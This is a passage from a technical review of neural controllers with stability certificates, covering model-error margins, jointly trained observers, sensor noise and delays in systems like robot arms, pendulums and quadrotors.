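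The margin can also be very large. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate that M may be as high as 600, so even a model error of 0.001 would require a margin of 0.6. On a simulated two-joint arm carrying 0.4 kg, the adaptive controller alone had a tracking error of 0.417 radians. The best version, which added the learned correction and the shield with no margin for model error, reduced this to 0.247. With a margin of 0.5, the error rose to 0.443.

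With normal friction, 0.4 kg was also the only one of eight payloads at which the learned system beat the adaptive controller. With no payload its error was 22 radians, more than three full turns, compared with 0.5 for the adaptive controller. The paper attributes this partly to the shield, which divides by the square of the torque's effect on V. When that effect is close to zero, tiny numerical errors produce large torques. On a simulated seven-joint arm, the learned system's error was 1.7 per cent above that of a conventional controller with an exact model.

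### Estimating the state from measurements

The certificates so far assume that the controller receives the full state. Many machines have sensors for only part of it, such as a pendulum's angle but not its speed. An observer estimates the full state by running a copy of the model and correcting the estimate when the predicted measurement differs from the actual one.

A wrong state estimate can make V rise even if the controller is good. In the scalar example, let the controller act on an estimate that differs from the true state by q, and suppose the observer halves q at each step. While the motor is below its limit, the next state is 0.5x − 0.7q. If x is 0 and q is 0.5, the state moves from equilibrium to −0.35, so |x| rises. But |x| + 2|q| falls from 1 to 0.85 in the same step. This sum always falls here, because its next value is at most 0.5|x| + 1.7|q|. V must therefore depend on both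 the state and the estimation error.

The region of attraction also depends on both. At x = 2.2, a controller whose state estimate is 0 applies no input, and one step without input puts the system beyond recovery, as in the first section.

For linear systems, engineers can design the observer and the controller separately, but this does not carry over to nonlinear ones. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a neural controller, a neural observer and V together. The observer computes its next estimate from the known dynamics and adds

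φ(x̂, y − ŷ) − φ(x̂, 0),

where x̂ is the current estimate, y the measurement and ŷ the measurement that x̂ predicts. The correction is zero when the two measurements agree, so a correct estimate stays correct. The controller receives y as well as x̂, which lets it distinguish some states that have the same estimate. The group also had to penalise the observer's prediction errors during training, since otherwise the observer easily became unstable.

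They certified two systems and describe the results as the first formal guarantees for neural control from partial measurements. The first is a pendulum with only its angle measured and a motor that can produce a third of the maximum gravitational torque, and verification took 94 seconds. The second is a planar quadrotor that has to hold a constant height using six laser range readings, each cut off at 5 metres. It has four state variables and four estimation errors, and verification took 8.9 hours. Shi and colleagues also define V over the state and the estimation error.

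Yang and colleagues assume that only the initial state is uncertain. Their sensor has no noise and their observer uses the exact equations, so neither certificate includes a margin for error. If noise in the scalar example adds as much as 0.01 to the estimation error at each step, that error can settle at 0.02 and the state can settle 0.028 from the origin. A certificate for a real laser sensor would need a similar allowance in all eight dimensions.

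### Checking a certificate on a machine

The experiments in all of these papers are simulations. Zhou and colleagues leave noisy measurements and real systems to future work, and Dawson and colleagues do the same for hardware, delays and errors in the estimated state. Chow and colleagues ran a policy on a real Fetch robot, but they had trained it to limit an expected cost, so the trial did not test a stability certificate.

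On a physical machine, an engineer could estimate the model error e by comparing predicted and measured next states, and could record V to see whether it decreases. Neither check is complete, because future errors may exceed the largest one recorded, and a sample of states without violations does not prove the decrease condition.

Sensor noise also hides small drops in V. If the readings in the scalar example are accurate to 0.01, the measured change in |x| can be off by 0.02. The engineer then cannot confirm a decrease within 0.04 of the origin or beyond 2.4, the same two places where the margin argument fails first.

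A delay can invalidate a certificate even when the system remains stable. Suppose the controller in the example acts on the previous state instead of the current one, so the next state is 1.2 times the current state minus 0.7 times the previous one. From two successive states of 0.5, the system moves to 0.25, then −0.05, then −0.235. In the last step |x| rises almost fivefold, although the system converges. A valid V would have to depend on both the current and the previous state, which doubles the number of variables the verifier has to cover.
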